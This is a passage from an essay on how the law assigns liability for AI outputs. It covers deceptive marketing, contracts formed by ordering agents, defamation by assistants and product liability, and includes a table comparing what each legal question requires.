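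The allegation of deceptive marketing is about OpenAI's own claims about safety, so it does not require ChatGPT to be a speaker. ChatGPT's outputs are evidence that those claims were false, much as crash records could show that an advertisement for a car's brakes was false.

### Agents that place orders and accept terms

The law does not always require a person to perform the speech acts that a contract seems to need, an offer and an acceptance. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts even if no person has reviewed their actions. So if a museum café's chatbot confirms a booking, the café probably cannot get out of the booking by showing that none of its staff read the message.

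Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two museum tickets, and it buys twelve and accepts terms that rule out refunds. The user chose the agent and could perhaps have set a spending limit, while the developer could have built in a confirmation step. The museum saw only an ordinary order. These are reasons to hold the user to the purchase and let the user seek compensation from the developer, unless the museum had reason to suspect a mistake.

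If the museum's side of the sale was automatic too, there may be no person whose state of mind shows whether it suspected a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority decided whether the side that gained had known of the mistake by looking at what its programmer had known, because the program could only follow the programmer's instructions. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, since its developers do not decide in advance how it will respond to each order.

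### Speakers without liability, statements without authors

The table shows what the different legal questions require. None of them requires the model itself to be a speaker.

| Legal question | Does it need a statement attributable to someone? | Does it need a state of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case | Yes, the company's | No, a lack of reasonable care is enough |
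| Defamation, as in Walters's case | Yes, one that a reasonable reader would take as fact | For a public figure, knowledge or recklessness; otherwise usually negligence |
| Defective design, as in Garcia's case | No | No |
| First Amendment defence | It needs expression, though perhaps not a statement | Perhaps a human choice to express something |
| Deceptive marketing, as the states allege | Yes, the company's claims about its product | Depends on the state's law |
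| Contract through an agent | Yes, an offer or acceptance that binds a person or company | Usually not, but knowledge can matter after a mistake |

Calling models speakers would not by itself free companies from liability, though some people worry that it would, and Air Canada's argument shows why. A museum attendant is a speaker, and the museum can still be liable when the attendant misinforms visitors at work. Companies would escape liability only if the model's responsibility replaced theirs, which would leave the misinformed person with a claim against something that cannot pay. A company might also benefit if courts treated the output as protected speech, but that defence can rest on the rights of users, so it does not depend on the model being a speaker.

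The opposite worry is that harmful statements will have no author. Suppose a general-purpose assistant falsely tells visitors that the museum's director is a thief, and they believe it. If the assistant is only a tool and nobody published the accusation, the director has no claim for defamation. Product liability may not help, because courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Companies may also want to claim the benefits of speech without its responsibilities. Goldman remarks in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that if the defendants in Garcia's case did not claim to be publishers, their role under the First Amendment was unclear.

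The law could close this gap by treating the company that supplies the assistant as the publisher of its output, whether or not anyone meant it. The director would still have to show fault, which would be easier if the company had ignored a complaint and the assistant had kept repeating the accusation. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, lawmakers would have to decide whether it or the director should bear the harm from the remaining mistakes, a question that a theory of assertion would not settle.
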